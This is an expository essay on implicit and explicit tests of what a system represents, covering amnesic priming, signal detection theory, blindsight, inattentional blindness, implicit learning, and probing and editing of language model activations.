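# Implicit and explicit tests of what a system represents

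## What explicit and implicit tests measure

People often carry information that they cannot state, so psychologists test for information in two ways. In an explicit test, the experimenter asks a person to state or judge the information, such as which words appeared on a list. In an implicit test, the experimenter looks for the effect of the same information on a response that does not require the person to report it, such as how quickly the person reads those words. The distinction grew out of research on amnesia, and researchers now also use it with infants, animals and AI language models.

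Amnesia here means a syndrome in which some kinds of brain damage leave perception, language and general intelligence more or less intact but make people extremely forgetful. A patient may meet the same doctor many times and never learn the doctor's name. Warrington and Weiskrantz (1968), in *New Method of Testing Long-term Retention with Special Reference to Amnesic Patients*, observed that such patients' performance on tests of recent memory drops sharply within minutes. But clinicians had long suspected that these patients retain something of their experiences. Schacter (1987), in *Implicit Memory*, retells an example that Sergei Korsakoff described in 1889. Korsakoff had given a patient an electric shock. The patient didn't remember the shock, but when he saw the case that held the apparatus, he remarked that Korsakoff had probably come to electrify him. Korsakoff proposed that amnesic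 patients keep memory traces that are too weak to reach consciousness but strong enough to influence their thinking.

### Priming in amnesia

Warrington and Weiskrantz tested this suspicion. Roediger (1990), in *Implicit Memory*, describes their 1970 experiment, in which four amnesic patients and 16 people without brain damage studied words and then took four tests. In the two explicit tests, they wrote down as many of the words as they could (recall) and picked out the studied words from a longer list (recognition). In the two implicit tests, they tried to name words with degraded letters and to complete three-letter stems such as TAB (for TABLE). The patients did worse than the controls on the explicit tests, but earlier study helped them about as much as it helped the controls on the implicit ones. Psychologists call this benefit priming. The controls did slightly better on the stems,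 but the difference was not statistically significant. With only four patients, this is weak evidence that priming was equal in the two groups. Stronger evidence for normal priming in amnesia comes from the many later replications with other patients and tasks.

Amnesic patients may do better at completing word stems than at free recall simply because each stem gives them three letters of the answer. Peter Graf, Larry Squire and George Mandler tested this in 1984 by using the same three-letter stems for both the explicit and implicit tests and changing only the instruction. When told to write the first word that came to mind, patients and controls produced studied words equally often, and more often than expected by chance, but when told to use each stem as a cue to recall a studied word, controls did far better. Schacter (1985), in *Priming of Old and New Knowledge in Amnesic Patients and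 Normal Subjects*, treats the instruction as the decisive variable. This seems right, since the cues were identical and the controls' advantage therefore came from something they did when they tried to remember.

Schacter and Graf (1986), in *Preserved learning in amnesic patients*, used a harder version of the task. Twelve patients and 12 matched controls studied unrelated pairs such as WINDOW and REASON and made up a sentence linking each pair. Later they completed stems such as REA with the first word that came to mind. People who had never seen the list produced the target word about 10% of the time. After study, the rate was about 20% when the stem appeared beside a different word and 30–35% when it appeared beside its original partner. Patients and controls did not differ. But when shown only WINDOW and asked for its partner, the patients were severely impaired. They had learned a new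 association between two words but could not produce it on request. Schacter and Graf also report that this kind of priming may survive only in mild and moderate amnesia, and that it disappeared when participants had only compared the number of vowels in the two words.

Korsakoff's weak traces would explain much of this. If memory has a single strength, and the stem test requires less of it than recall does, amnesic patients will pass the stem test and fail at recall. Psychologists call a disagreement between two tests of the same knowledge a dissociation. A dissociation in one direction cannot rule out this account. Schacter's 1985 experiment with idioms is more informative. Six severely amnesic patients, six matched controls and six students studied idioms such as "sour grapes" and recombined phrases such as "sour potatoes". They then saw the first word of each phrase and wrote whatever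 came to mind, and afterwards tried to recall the phrases.

| Share of phrases produced | Patients | Matched controls | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idioms, first word that came to mind | 21% | 23% | 29% |
| Idioms, free recall | 0% | 31% | 40% |
| Idioms, recall with the first word as cue | 21% | 54% | 75% |
| Recombined phrases, first word that came to mind | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Recombined phrases, recall with the first word as cue | 0% | 35% | 75% |

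The students recalled three quarters of the recombined phrases but showed no priming for them. An account in which both tests measure strength on a single scale, and priming is merely the easier test, cannot explain that result. The groups were small, but healthy people show the same thing in other experiments. Roediger describes one by Larry Jacoby in which students read a word such as COLD alone, read it after "hot", or produced it from "hot". Later they recognised the words they had produced best and the words they had read alone worst. When they had to read words flashed for about 30 milliseconds, the order reversed. If both tests drew on one memory trace, a way of studying that improved performance on one test should not worsen it on the other.

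Dissociations between implicit and explicit tests do not show that the brain has two memory stores. Schacter introduced "implicit" and "explicit" to describe what a person experiences at the time of the test, and left open how many memory systems are involved. Roediger thinks that general principles covering both kinds of test can explain many of the dissociations. Amnesia can also impair implicit memory. In *Impaired Implicit Memory for Gist Information in Amnesia*, Verfaellie, Page and colleagues had patients study sets of words that all pointed to a theme word missing from the list. The patients showed normal priming for the studied words but were impaired on the missing theme word under both implicit and explicit instructions.

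### Reported, decodable and used

Explicit and implicit tests both record behaviour. A third source of evidence is internal measurement, which records activity inside the system, such as a brain signal or the activity of units in an artificial neural network. Implicit tests and internal measurements support different conclusions, though people sometimes treat them as the same thing because neither relies on what a person reports. A primed stem completion shows that the studied word influenced the patient's behaviour, while a brain recording that distinguishes studied words from new ones shows only that the difference exists somewhere in the signal.

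These conclusions differ in whether the information is reported, decodable or used. Information is reported when the system states it in answer to an explicit test. It is decodable when an outside observer can recover it from the system's internal states, whether or not the system does anything with it. It is used when changing the system's internal representation of it changes what the system does. Suppose a scanner could tell which words an amnesic patient had studied, but the patient neither recognised the words nor completed stems with them. The information would be decodable, with no sign of use. Priming comes closer to showing use, because the experimenter changes the patient's internal state by presenting or withholding a word, and the patient's completions change as a result. But presenting a word alters much more than the memory of that word, so researchers prefer to alter the representation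 directly when they can.

### Sensitivity and response criterion

Some apparent cases of knowledge without awareness arise because the observer is cautious about saying yes. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, separates how well an observer can detect a signal from how readily the observer says yes. In the theory, every trial produces an amount of internal evidence that varies at random but tends to be higher when a signal is present. The observer says yes when the evidence passes a cut-off called the response criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence with a signal and the average without one, in units of the random variation.

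Both quantities follow from two proportions: the hit rate H, or how often the observer says yes when a signal is present, and the false alarm rate F, or how often the observer says yes when there is none. Let z convert a proportion into the matching position on a standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0. Then, if the evidence varies equally in both cases:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

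A value of c above zero means that the observer is biased towards saying no. Suppose a person watching for faint flashes reports 50% of them and says yes on 2% of the blank trials. Since z(0.02) is about −2.05, d′ is about 2.05 and c is about 1.03. The experimenter then switches to a forced choice, in which a flash comes in one of two intervals and the person must say which. Caution no longer matters, because the person only has to pick the interval with more evidence. The theory predicts a correct choice with probability Φ(d′/√2), or about 93%, where Φ is the cumulative normal curve.

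So the same person denies seeing half the flashes and locates nearly all of them. The contrast grows with a stricter criterion. At the same d′, an observer who reports only 5% of the flashes would raise a false alarm on about one in ten thousand blank trials, and would still choose correctly 93% of the time. Both results come from one kind of evidence and one level of sensitivity, even though together they would look like strong evidence of unconscious sight. A claim that two tests reveal different knowledge therefore needs a difference in d′, measured in comparable units, and not just a high forced-choice score with a low rate of yes answers. Blindsight, in which patients with damage to the visual cortex locate things they say they cannot see, raises the same issue.

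Caution could explain why an amnesic patient says no to a studied word on a recognition test, but Schacter's patients also had severe trouble with standard memory tests that included forced-choice recognition, where reluctance to say yes doesn't lower the score. A response criterion could produce the reversal in Jacoby's experiment only if it shifted separately for each way of studying, in opposite directions on the two tests.

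### Mixed processes and Jacoby's equations

The labels "implicit" and "explicit" describe tests, and may not describe the mental processes people use to complete them. Moscovitch (1994), following Jacoby, doubts that any memory test is process-pure, meaning that it depends on only one mental process. A healthy participant completing stems may notice that they match the list and start recalling on purpose, though Roediger thinks this rarely happens. A word may also simply come to mind while someone is trying to recall. In the idiom experiment, the patients scored 21% on cued recall, exactly their rate when they wrote whatever came to mind, and they produced nothing in free recall. Their cued recall score therefore probably reflected little or no recollection, even though the test was explicit.

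Jacoby's response in 1991 was to stop looking for a pure test and to set the two processes against each other. In the word-stem form of his process dissociation procedure, people study a list and then complete stems under two instructions. Under inclusion, they complete the stem with a studied word, or failing that with the first word that comes to mind. Under exclusion, they must complete it with a word that was not on the list. A studied word that slips through under exclusion must have come to mind without the person recollecting where it came from. If R is the probability of recollecting a word, and A the probability that it comes to mind automatically, then:

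Inclusion = R + A(1 − R)

Exclusion = A(1 − R)

Suppose people complete 0.61 of the stems with studied words under inclusion and 0.36 under exclusion. Subtracting gives R = 0.25, and dividing the exclusion score by 1 − R gives A = 0.36 / 0.75 = 0.48. Part of A doesn't reflect memory, because people complete some stems with the target word even when they haven't studied it. An experimenter therefore still has to compare A with the completion rate for unstudied words.

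The second term of the inclusion equation, A(1 − R), is correct only if the two processes are independent, meaning that a word is equally likely to come to mind automatically whether or not the person recollects it. This is hard to check because nobody observes either process alone, and there is reason to doubt it, since words that are easy to recollect may also be words that come to mind automatically. At the extremes, A equals the inclusion score, 0.61, if every recollected word would also have come to mind automatically, and the exclusion score, 0.36, if the two processes never happen together. The estimate of recollection is 0.25 in both of these cases and under independence.

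The choice matters most when an experimenter compares conditions. If distracted participants score 0.48 under both instructions, their R is zero and their A is 0.48, whatever the relation between the processes. If the processes are independent, distraction has abolished recollection and left the automatic influence unchanged, which is the kind of result people cite as evidence for two separate processes. But with the same scores, distraction has lowered A from 0.61 if recollected words always come to mind automatically as well, and raised it from 0.36 if the two never coincide. The procedure improves on treating a stem test as a direct measure of unconscious memory, but it still requires an assumption about how recollection and automatic influence are related.

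### Rules that a system follows without stating them

The examples so far have involved a single word or flash, but much of what people know takes the form of rules. In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, what the speaker does with that knowledge on a given occasion. Similarly, someone who knows how to multiply will still get the product of two six-digit numbers wrong without pencil and paper, because working memory is limited. A test's task demands are whatever it requires beyond the knowledge it is meant to measure, such as holding a long question in mind or answering in a fixed format. These demands can lead a test to underestimate a system's knowledge.

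Success on a test can also mislead us about what a system represents. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) describes an image classifier that labelled pictures of horses correctly because all the horse pictures in its training data carried a watermark. The same difficulty affects Chomsky's view that speakers have tacit knowledge of grammatical rules they cannot put into words. The philosopher W. V. Quine replied that many different sets of rules fit the same behaviour. This leaves open what makes one set, rather than another, the one that guides a speaker who states none of them.

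Budding applies the philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 account of tacit knowledge to language models. Davies places tacit knowledge between having a rule explicitly and merely conforming to it. A system has a rule explicitly if it stores a statement of the rule and looks it up. It merely conforms to the rule if its inputs and outputs happen to fit. Tacit knowledge requires that the rule describe the causes of the system's behaviour. Budding's example is a small network that correctly completes sentences about tourist sights with "Paris" or "Berlin". One such network might have memorised every sentence separately. Another might process all the sentences about the Eiffel Tower through one shared internal mechanism, and all those about the Brandenburg Gate through another. The two networks could behave identically on every question in the test, but only the second has tacit knowledge of where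 the Eiffel Tower is.

Davies's main requirement, causal systematicity, is that cases related in meaning must have a common cause inside the system, which here is the shared mechanism. He also requires that the inputs and outputs mean something, and that related inputs share a physical property that sends them to the same mechanism. An experimenter can use this account to address Quine's question by intervening on the networks. Changing the mechanism in the second network changes every answer about the Eiffel Tower together, whereas changing the route for one sentence in the first network leaves the other sentences unaffected.

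Davies thought that neural networks would fail the requirement of a shared property, because a network represents the same word slightly differently in each context. Budding weakens the requirement from identical representations to similar ones, and argues that language models then qualify. The evidence comes from a 2022 study by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who edited a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in another city. The change carried over to most paraphrases and left most unrelated facts alone. Budding rightly calls this evidence preliminary, since both results had exceptions and a later replication found that edits in other parts of the network worked about as well. A successful edit therefore does not show where the model stores a fact. Budding sets aside the further dispute over whether a shared mechanism should be called "knowledge", and the mechanism is what matters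 for deciding what a system represents.

### Measurements inside a language model

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A token's probability is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. A program then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. If researchers ask a yes-or-no question, they can read the answer margin, which is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", before the program picks a token. A model that always writes "no" may still have a smaller margin in favour of "no" when the true answer is yes. It would then have good sensitivity but a badly placed threshold, like the cautious observer of flashes.

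These scores are still outputs. To produce them, the model passes the text through dozens of layers, each of which turns every token into a list of numbers, often several thousand, called hidden activations. To find out whether the activations carry information about some property, such as whether a statement is true, researchers collect them for many statements with known labels and train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the label from the activations. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. A common measure of success is AUC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The forced choice measures the same thing, and the observer of faint flashes would have an AUC of 0.93.

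A probe can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with the model, because with enough weights of its own it can learn the answers from its training examples. The minimum precaution is to test it on statements it has not seen. Testing it on new topics is better, since a probe trained on statements about cities may have learned something about cities rather than about truth. Researchers also use control tasks. For a probe that sorts nouns from verbs, they give each word in the vocabulary a random label and train an identical probe to predict it. The language model cannot have learned these labels, so any success on them comes from the probe's ability to memorise words. A score of 95% on nouns and verbs is poor evidence that the model represents parts of speech if the control probe scores 92%, and much better evidence if it scores 60%. Even then, the result shows only that the property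 can be decoded from the activations. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see how the output responds.

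## Sight that people do not report

Most signals from the eyes reach the primary visual cortex, at the back of the brain, before other areas process them further. The left half of this cortex serves the right side of the visual field, and vice versa. People who lose one half, for example through a stroke, become blind on the opposite side in both eyes. If a light flashes there, they say they see nothing. But when an experimenter makes them guess where the light was, or which of two shapes appeared, some of them do much better than chance. Researchers call this blindsight. It may depend on smaller visual pathways that bypass the primary visual cortex. *The nature of blindsight* (Derrien, Garric and colleagues, 2022) traces these pathways through structures deep in the brain to areas that process movement.

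Most researchers take blindsight to show that people can respond deliberately to things they are not aware of. A minority think the patients see weakly but are reluctant to call it seeing, like the cautious observer who reported half the flashes but located nearly all of them.

### The patients DB and GY

In 1974 Weiskrantz and Warrington, who had earlier found preserved priming in amnesia, published experiments with other colleagues on a patient known as DB. He had damage to his right visual cortex and reported seeing nothing on his left. They first asked him to move his eyes to where he guessed a light had flashed. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* reports that his eye movements matched the light's position only weakly, but when he pointed with a finger, the match was very clear. He could also tell an X from an O,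 and a horizontal line from a vertical one, well above chance.

DB's abilities were narrower than this suggests. The philosopher Ian Phillips reports in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021) that DB fell to chance when the lines in the two figures had matching orientations, and that he couldn't tell a straight-sided triangle from a curved one. He had probably told X from O by the slant of the lines, without seeing either shape. But *Can blindsight be superior to 'sighted-sight'?* reports a forced-choice experiment in which he reliably detected a small striped patch with only 7% contrast on his blind side and was at chance on his sighted side. Phillips doubts that DB is a pure case of blindsight, because metal clips in his brain prevented researchers from mapping the damage and he later seemed to recover some sight.

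Most of the argument is therefore about GY, who lost nearly all of his left primary visual cortex in a traffic accident at the age of eight. In a 1997 experiment, Robert Kentridge and colleagues flashed a black disc in one of two short intervals, and GY had to say which one it appeared in. At two positions on his blind side he was right 98% and 97% of the time, but he reported being aware of the disc on only 65% and 62% of trials. Navindra Persaud and colleagues later showed GY weaker stimuli on his good side, so that he was equally accurate on both sides. He reported awareness on 43% of trials on the good side and 3% on the blind side.

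### Weak sight and a strict criterion

In *Blindsight and visual awareness* (1998), Azzopardi and Cowey measured GY's response criterion, c. It was 1.867 in a yes/no test, as Phillips reports, and close to zero in a forced choice. With a d′ of 1, GY would be right 76% of the time in a forced choice between two intervals, but only 54% of the time in a yes/no test with this strict criterion and half the trials blank.

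Phillips argues that blindsight is badly degraded conscious vision that patients don't acknowledge because their criterion is strict. If so, their reports should change with the question, and GY's did. In 2001 Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth flashed a bright spot at many positions on GY's blind side. When told to press a button if he saw something, he almost never pressed, except near the centre of his vision, where some cortex had survived. When told to press if he was aware of something, he pressed for spots across large parts of the blind field. GY has compared moving stimuli to "a black shadow moving on a black background". For faint ones, he suggested that his awareness score should be "minus one or minus two", which makes little sense unless some of what he called unawareness was very dim awareness.

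GY also had reasons to be cautious about reporting sight. Whatever he sees on that side has no colour or shape, so he may not think it counts as "seeing". He has thought of himself as half blind since childhood, and he has spent much of his adult life as a research participant whose importance depends on his not seeing.

Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* (2021), accept that GY is sometimes aware that something has happened, but reply that this kind of awareness can't explain how he tells one thing from another. For instance, a person might learn from a movement of their own eyes that a flash has occurred, and still have no experience of what flashed.

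For colour, Phillips has a fairly good answer. GY could identify a patch as red or green almost perfectly, but not if the experimenters uncovered it slowly. He told red from blue 92% of the time, but only 48% of the time if he opened his eyes after the patch had appeared. So he was apparently responding to how strongly a sudden change stood out, which would require only a vague feeling that varies in strength. It is harder to explain how GY could use such a feeling to judge which way something moved. In 1998 Semir Zeki and Dominic ffytche tested him on direction of motion in blocks of 50 trials. In most blocks his accuracy and his reports of awareness rose and fell together, as Phillips would predict, but in some he reported no awareness and was still clearly better than chance. Phillips attributes these blocks to boredom or to GY's guesses about what the experimenters expected.

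### Yes/no and forced-choice sensitivity

If caution alone explains why people don't report what they see, d′ should be the same in yes/no and forced-choice tests. Choosing between two intervals gives an uncorrected d′ that is √2 times higher for the same signal, because the person has two samples to compare, so experimenters correct for this before comparing the tests.

*Brain-Stimulation Induced Blindsight* (Lloyd, Abrahamyan and Harris, 2013) made the comparison in healthy people. In the first experiment, ten volunteers, including the three researchers, looked for a faint bar tilted to the left or right. A tenth of a second after the bar appeared, a magnetic pulse to the back of the head disrupted their visual cortex. Like blindsight patients, the volunteers often named the tilt of bars they said they hadn't seen. But across three experiments, d′ did not really differ between their reports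 of seeing the bar and their judgments of its tilt. Other researchers had described the same behaviour under brain stimulation as unconscious vision.

With moving targets, GY's sensitivity was the same in both tests, so a strict criterion was enough to explain the difference in his answers. With static targets, his sensitivity was higher in forced choice than in yes/no, even after the correction, which a fixed criterion can't explain. Phillips points out that the √2 rule often fails in healthy people too. But it held for the healthy people whom Azzopardi and Cowey tested, and Michel and Lau note that it also held in GY's good field, so a general fault in the rule probably doesn't explain his result with static targets.

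Azzopardi and Cowey later suggested that GY's criterion was unstable. If a criterion varies from trial to trial with standard deviation s, in the same units as d′, then the sensitivity measured in a yes/no test falls to

d′ / √(1 + s²)

With s = 1, a true d′ of 1.4 would be measured as 1. Forced-choice tests avoid this problem. Azzopardi and Cowey also found that GY's answers to some stimuli depended on his previous answers, as expected if he kept adjusting his criterion.

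This would preserve the single-signal account, but it doesn't explain why the criterion was unstable only for static targets. Phillips suggests that GY uses his blind side so little in everyday life that he lacks the past experience needed to keep the criterion stable. Michel and Lau reply that this should affect moving targets too, unless he uses motion on that side in daily life, for which there is no evidence. They think the criterion may vary because GY has no conscious experience of static targets to keep it stable. On that view, the instability results from blindsight and can't be used to explain it away. Neither side has direct evidence for its explanation.

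Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, found the same gap in two macaques with damage to the primary visual cortex on one side. On the affected side, the monkeys were more sensitive in forced-choice tests than in yes/no tests. They showed no such difference when they looked for very faint targets on the normal side. Because the gap also appears in monkeys, GY's image of himself as a famous patient and his wish to please experimenters probably do not explain it, though an unstable criterion still might.

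### The exclusion task

In 2008 Persaud and Alan Cowey tested GY with a visual version of Jacoby's exclusion procedure. They showed him a striped square in the upper or lower part of one side of his vision. Under inclusion instructions he had to say where it was, and under exclusion instructions he had to say where it was not. On his good side he improved at both as the contrast increased. On his blind side, at high contrast, he chose the square's actual location 64% of the time under inclusion and 62% under exclusion. By Jacoby's equations, the contribution of conscious sight would be 0.64 − 0.62, or 0.02.

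Phillips replies that exclusion still depends on a criterion. GY may have picked the place with the stronger signal unless he definitely saw the square, and only then picked the other place. With a strict criterion for "definitely saw", he would give nearly the same answers under both instructions. This is possible, but someone with a faint impression of where the square was could also have always picked the opposite place and been right about 64% of the time. We can't tell from GY's scores why he didn't. Phillips points out that Persaud and Cowey's reading leaves a similar puzzle. If GY can use unconscious information to make a slow, deliberate choice, it is unclear why he can't use it to make the opposite choice.

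### Scales with more than two answers

A patient who has to choose between "seen" and "guessed" may report a very weak experience as "guessed". The Perceptual Awareness Scale therefore offers four answers: no experience, a brief glimpse, an almost clear experience and a clear experience. The first blindsight patient tested on it, GR, was accurate only when she reported some experience, but she completed just 33 trials, spread over 11 positions and three durations.

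Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, ran a larger test with SL, a woman who had lost her entire left primary visual cortex to a stroke. She did 320 trials for each of five features, first with the two-way report. On the trials she called guesses, she was right about orientation 56.9% of the time, colour 60.4% and contrast 61.0%, all above chance. When she used the four-point scale, she was above chance only on trials where she reported some awareness. Mazzi and colleagues conclude that SL's apparent blindsight was degraded conscious vision.

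That conclusion is stronger than the results support. Michel and Lau object that SL was at chance in four of the five tasks and still reported awareness on more than half the trials. If she could hardly do the tasks, it isn't surprising that she failed them when she reported no experience. The question also changed between experiments. In the first, SL said whether she had perceived the feature, such as the colour, and in the second she rated how clear her visual experience was. Someone could glimpse a patch without knowing its colour.

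The wording of a scale can matter as much as the number of steps. Derrien and colleagues describe a five-step scale that includes "I felt something", because patients often talk this way. Using this scale, about half the patients in one group could tell when a stimulus was present, yet they performed at chance in forced choice. This is the reverse of blindsight, and researchers still dispute it.

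### What a criterion is a criterion for

Phillips treats a strict criterion as a rule for responding, under which GY has the experience but doesn't report it. Michel and Lau's most important objection is that there may also be a perceptual criterion, a level of activity in the visual system below which the person has no experience at all. Brain cells that respond to elephants sometimes fire when no elephant is around, yet this doesn't give people faint experiences of elephants. If damage to the visual cortex raised this level, c would rise just as it does when someone becomes more cautious, and researchers couldn't use signal detection theory to distinguish the two.

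There is some independent evidence that the perceptual criterion can shift. Several perceptual illusions show up as changes in c, the measure of that criterion. In mice, researchers shifted the criterion by altering activity in the primary visual cortex from one presentation to the next, too quickly and unpredictably for the animals to have changed their strategy. This evidence doesn't show that GY has a raised perceptual criterion, but it weakens Phillips's claim that his account should win because it is simpler. Persaud's results with matched stimuli also count against general caution as an explanation. GY was as willing to bet money on his answers on the blind side as on the good side, although his bets tracked his accuracy less well on the blind side.

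Phillips can still say that GY has different kinds of experience on the two sides and applies a different criterion to each. A colour-blind driver may know from the lamp's position that a traffic light means stop, while a driver with normal vision knows it from the colour. Their experiences can differ even though they are equally accurate. This point about matched performance is fair, but it makes the view hard to test. Michel and Lau ask what result could count as a loss of awareness if every difference in reports at equal sensitivity is attributed to the criterion for reporting.

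### Inattentional blindness

People with healthy brains also deny seeing things in front of them. In a 1999 experiment, people counted basketball passes in a video while a woman in a gorilla suit walked through the game, and about half didn't report her. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, and most have concluded that people who say they noticed nothing did not see the object at all.

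Earlier studies usually asked people a single yes/no question after the object had appeared. This gave a hit rate but no false alarm rate, because the studies did not ask people who had been shown nothing. Suppose 71% of people say they noticed something. If 7% would say so with nothing there, their sensitivity (d′) is about 2.0 and they are cautious about saying yes (c is about 0.45). If 50% would say so, d′ is about 0.55 and they are biased towards saying yes. The hit rate is the same either way, so the earlier studies could not separate failing to see the object from being reluctant to report it.

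Nartker, Firestone, Phillips and colleagues (2025) added the missing trials in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*. They recruited more than 25,000 people for five experiments and kept about 19,000 after exclusions. In the first three, people judged which arm of a briefly flashed cross was longer, and on the fourth trial a coloured line also appeared. In the last two, they counted how often moving squares bounced off the walls of a box while an extra shape crossed the display for five seconds. Afterwards everyone said whether they had noticed anything new, and then had to guess a feature of it, such as its colour or side. In three of the experiments, between a quarter and a third of the people were shown no extra object and answered the same questions.

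| Experiment | People analysed | Shown the object and denied noticing | False alarms | d′ and c for noticing | d′ among those who denied noticing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 374 | 28.6% | not measured | not measured | side 0.51 |
| 2 | 1,261 | 27.7% | about 11% | 1.81 and 0.31 | colour 0.38 |
| 3 | 5,296 | 30.9% | not measured | not measured | side 0.34 (highly confident deniers only) |
| 4 | 1,278 | 57.3% | 6.3% | 1.33 and 0.85 | colour 0.82, shape 0.21, side 0.07 |
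| 5 | 10,830 | 29.0% | 7.2% | 2.01 and 0.45 | colour 0.12, shape 0.23, side 0.03 |

In all three experiments that measured the criterion, people were conservative about saying they had noticed the object, even when it stayed in view for five seconds. As a group, those who denied noticing anything could still report some of the object's features. In the first experiment, 63.6% of them chose the correct side. But their sensitivity was often slight. In the fifth experiment, it was equivalent to about 52% correct for colour and 55% for shape, and for side it was indistinguishable from zero. The high figure for colour in the fourth experiment is probably inflated, because people tended to guess that an object they had missed was the opposite colour to the squares they were watching. The 204 people who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing did better than chance, but the 601 who were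 one step less confident did not.

Each person contributed only one critical trial, because the object would no longer have been unexpected on a second. Nartker and colleagues pooled the answers and analysed them as if they came from one observer. People's criteria surely differ, which lowers the pooled sensitivity for colour and shape, just as an unstable criterion would lower GY's. The pooling is therefore unlikely to have created the effect.

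But a pooled result is weak evidence about any individual. In the first experiment, 63.6% of the deniers would have been right if about 27% knew the side and the rest guessed, or if all of them had a weak signal. A single answer also can't show whether the person registered the line, because half of those who guess will be right, and someone who did register it may press the wrong button or have noticed only its orientation. The experiments therefore refute the claim that everyone who denies noticing the object is blind to it, but they don't show how many are.

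They also do not show whether the deniers had any experience of the object. Nartker and colleagues tentatively conclude that the deniers probably did. A conservative c could mean that people were reluctant to report a faint experience or, as Michel and Lau argue about GY, that the signal was too weak to produce one.

When someone denies seeing a stimulus, an experimenter can conclude little about what their visual system registered without measuring their criterion for reporting it, which requires trials with no stimulus. A cautious criterion may not fully explain the denials. GY's criterion was very strict, but his sensitivity to static targets also differed between the two tests, which a strict and steady criterion would not cause.

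## Learning a pattern without being able to state it

A blindsight patient denies seeing one particular flash. People can also learn a pattern that runs through hundreds of stimuli and then be unable to say what it was. Psychologists call this implicit learning. In a typical experiment, people practise on material with a hidden pattern. The experimenter checks whether they become faster or more accurate, then tests whether they are aware of the pattern.

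### Artificial grammars and repeated displays

Arthur Reber began this line of research in 1967 with artificial grammars. Such a grammar is a small network of points joined by arrows, and each arrow has a letter. To make a string, the experimenter starts at the first point, follows arrows at random and writes down each letter until an arrow leads out of the network. In the standard task, people memorise some of these strings without knowing that there are rules, and then sort new strings into those that fit the rules and those that don't. They usually do better than chance but can't explain how. Reber concluded that they had learned the rules implicitly.

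In *Which Neural Network Architecture matches Human Behavior in Artificial Grammar Learning?*, Alamia, Gauducheau and colleagues (2019) tested 15 people on each of two grammars of this kind. Each person sorted 480 strings and saw after each answer whether it was right. The wrong strings differed from correct ones by a single letter, such as XXTJ instead of XXVJ. Accuracy rose well above chance, yet none of the 30 people could state any part of the rules afterwards.

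Participants may not have learned rules at all. A person who has often seen VJ and never seen TJ can reject XXTJ on that basis alone, but may not think that a remark about two letters counts when an experimenter asks for "the rules". According to several later theories, people learn fragments of two or three letters. If so, an experimenter who asks for rules is asking for something participants never learned, and their failure to answer is little evidence of whether they were aware of what they did learn.

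Contextual cueing, which Marvin Chun and Yuhong Jiang introduced in 1998, allows a closer match between the two tests. People search for a T lying on its side among a number of Ls and press a key to show which way it points. Typically, 12 arrangements of letters repeat in every block of trials, each with the T always in the same place, and another 12 are new each time. People speed up with practice, but more on the repeated arrangements, by 50 to more than 400 milliseconds. Afterwards the experimenter shows old and new arrangements and asks which look familiar, or replaces the T with another L and asks people to guess where it was. When the scores did not differ significantly from chance, researchers usually concluded that the learning was unconscious.

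### Short and noisy awareness tests

A score that doesn't differ significantly from chance on an awareness test can mean that people were unaware, or that the test was too weak to detect their awareness. Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2015), in *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning*, collected 181 awareness tests from 73 studies of contextual cueing. Of these, 21.5% gave a significant result, compared with the roughly 5% expected if nobody was aware. In the 96 tests with enough detail, people scored above chance by an average of 0.31 of the standard deviation between people. This is a small effect, and half the tests had 16 participants or fewer. A study with 16 people would detect an effect of this size only about 21% of the time, almost the same as the proportion of tests that were significant. Detecting it 80% of the time would take 84 people.

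The awareness tests were also short, rarely having more than 40 questions, while the search task often has over 500 trials. In an experiment by Smyth and Shanks, awareness was significantly above chance with 96 trials but not with 24. Across the literature, longer tests also detected awareness more often. This counts against the idea that the significant results were flukes that journals preferred to publish, because flukes should be most common in short tests. Even after Vadillo and colleagues removed every test that was significant on its own, the average effect was still above zero, at 0.16. But their results don't settle whether participants were aware in any given study. In a Bayesian analysis, most of the 96 tests favoured no awareness over awareness, but none strongly.

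Weak knowledge can speed up a search by an average of 100 milliseconds and still leave recognition close to chance. Meyen, Vadillo and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *No evidence for contextual cueing beyond explicit recognition* with the weights of newborn babies. Boys and girls differ by about 100 grams on average, and anyone who weighs many hundreds of them will find the difference. But individual weights have a standard deviation of about 400 grams, so d′ is 100/400, or 0.25, and someone who guesses a baby's sex from its weight will be right only about 55% of the time.

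Meyen and colleagues put the response-time and recognition tests of contextual cueing on one scale. Where they had data for individual trials, they labelled a trial "repeated" if the person had responded faster than that person's median time, and calculated d′ for these labels. Across 20 studies, they found little or no evidence that response times separated repeated from new arrangements better than people's recognition answers did. Those answers typically had a d′ of only 0.1 to 0.3. But response times also vary with where people happen to look first, so the method may underestimate what the visual system has learned.

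### Selecting the people who seem unaware

When a group shows some awareness, some researchers analyse only the people who scored at or below chance. If these people are still faster on repeated arrangements, they seem to have learned without awareness. In *Regressive research*, Shanks (2016) showed that this result will appear even if there is only one kind of knowledge.

Let S be how much a person has learned, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 across people. Let P be the milliseconds saved on repeated arrangements and A the score on the awareness test. Both depend on S, plus separate random errors e₁ and e₂ that have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

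P = 100S + 30e₁

A = 0.3S + e₂

Across everyone, P averages 100 and A averages 0.3. Among the roughly 39% of people with A at or below zero, measured awareness averages −0.73, but S averages 0.72. They therefore save 72 milliseconds on average, and their true awareness, 0.3S, averages 0.21. When Shanks simulated 200 people, the "unaware" ones saved 64 milliseconds. The model contains no unconscious knowledge, since someone with an S of zero has an expected score of zero on both tests.

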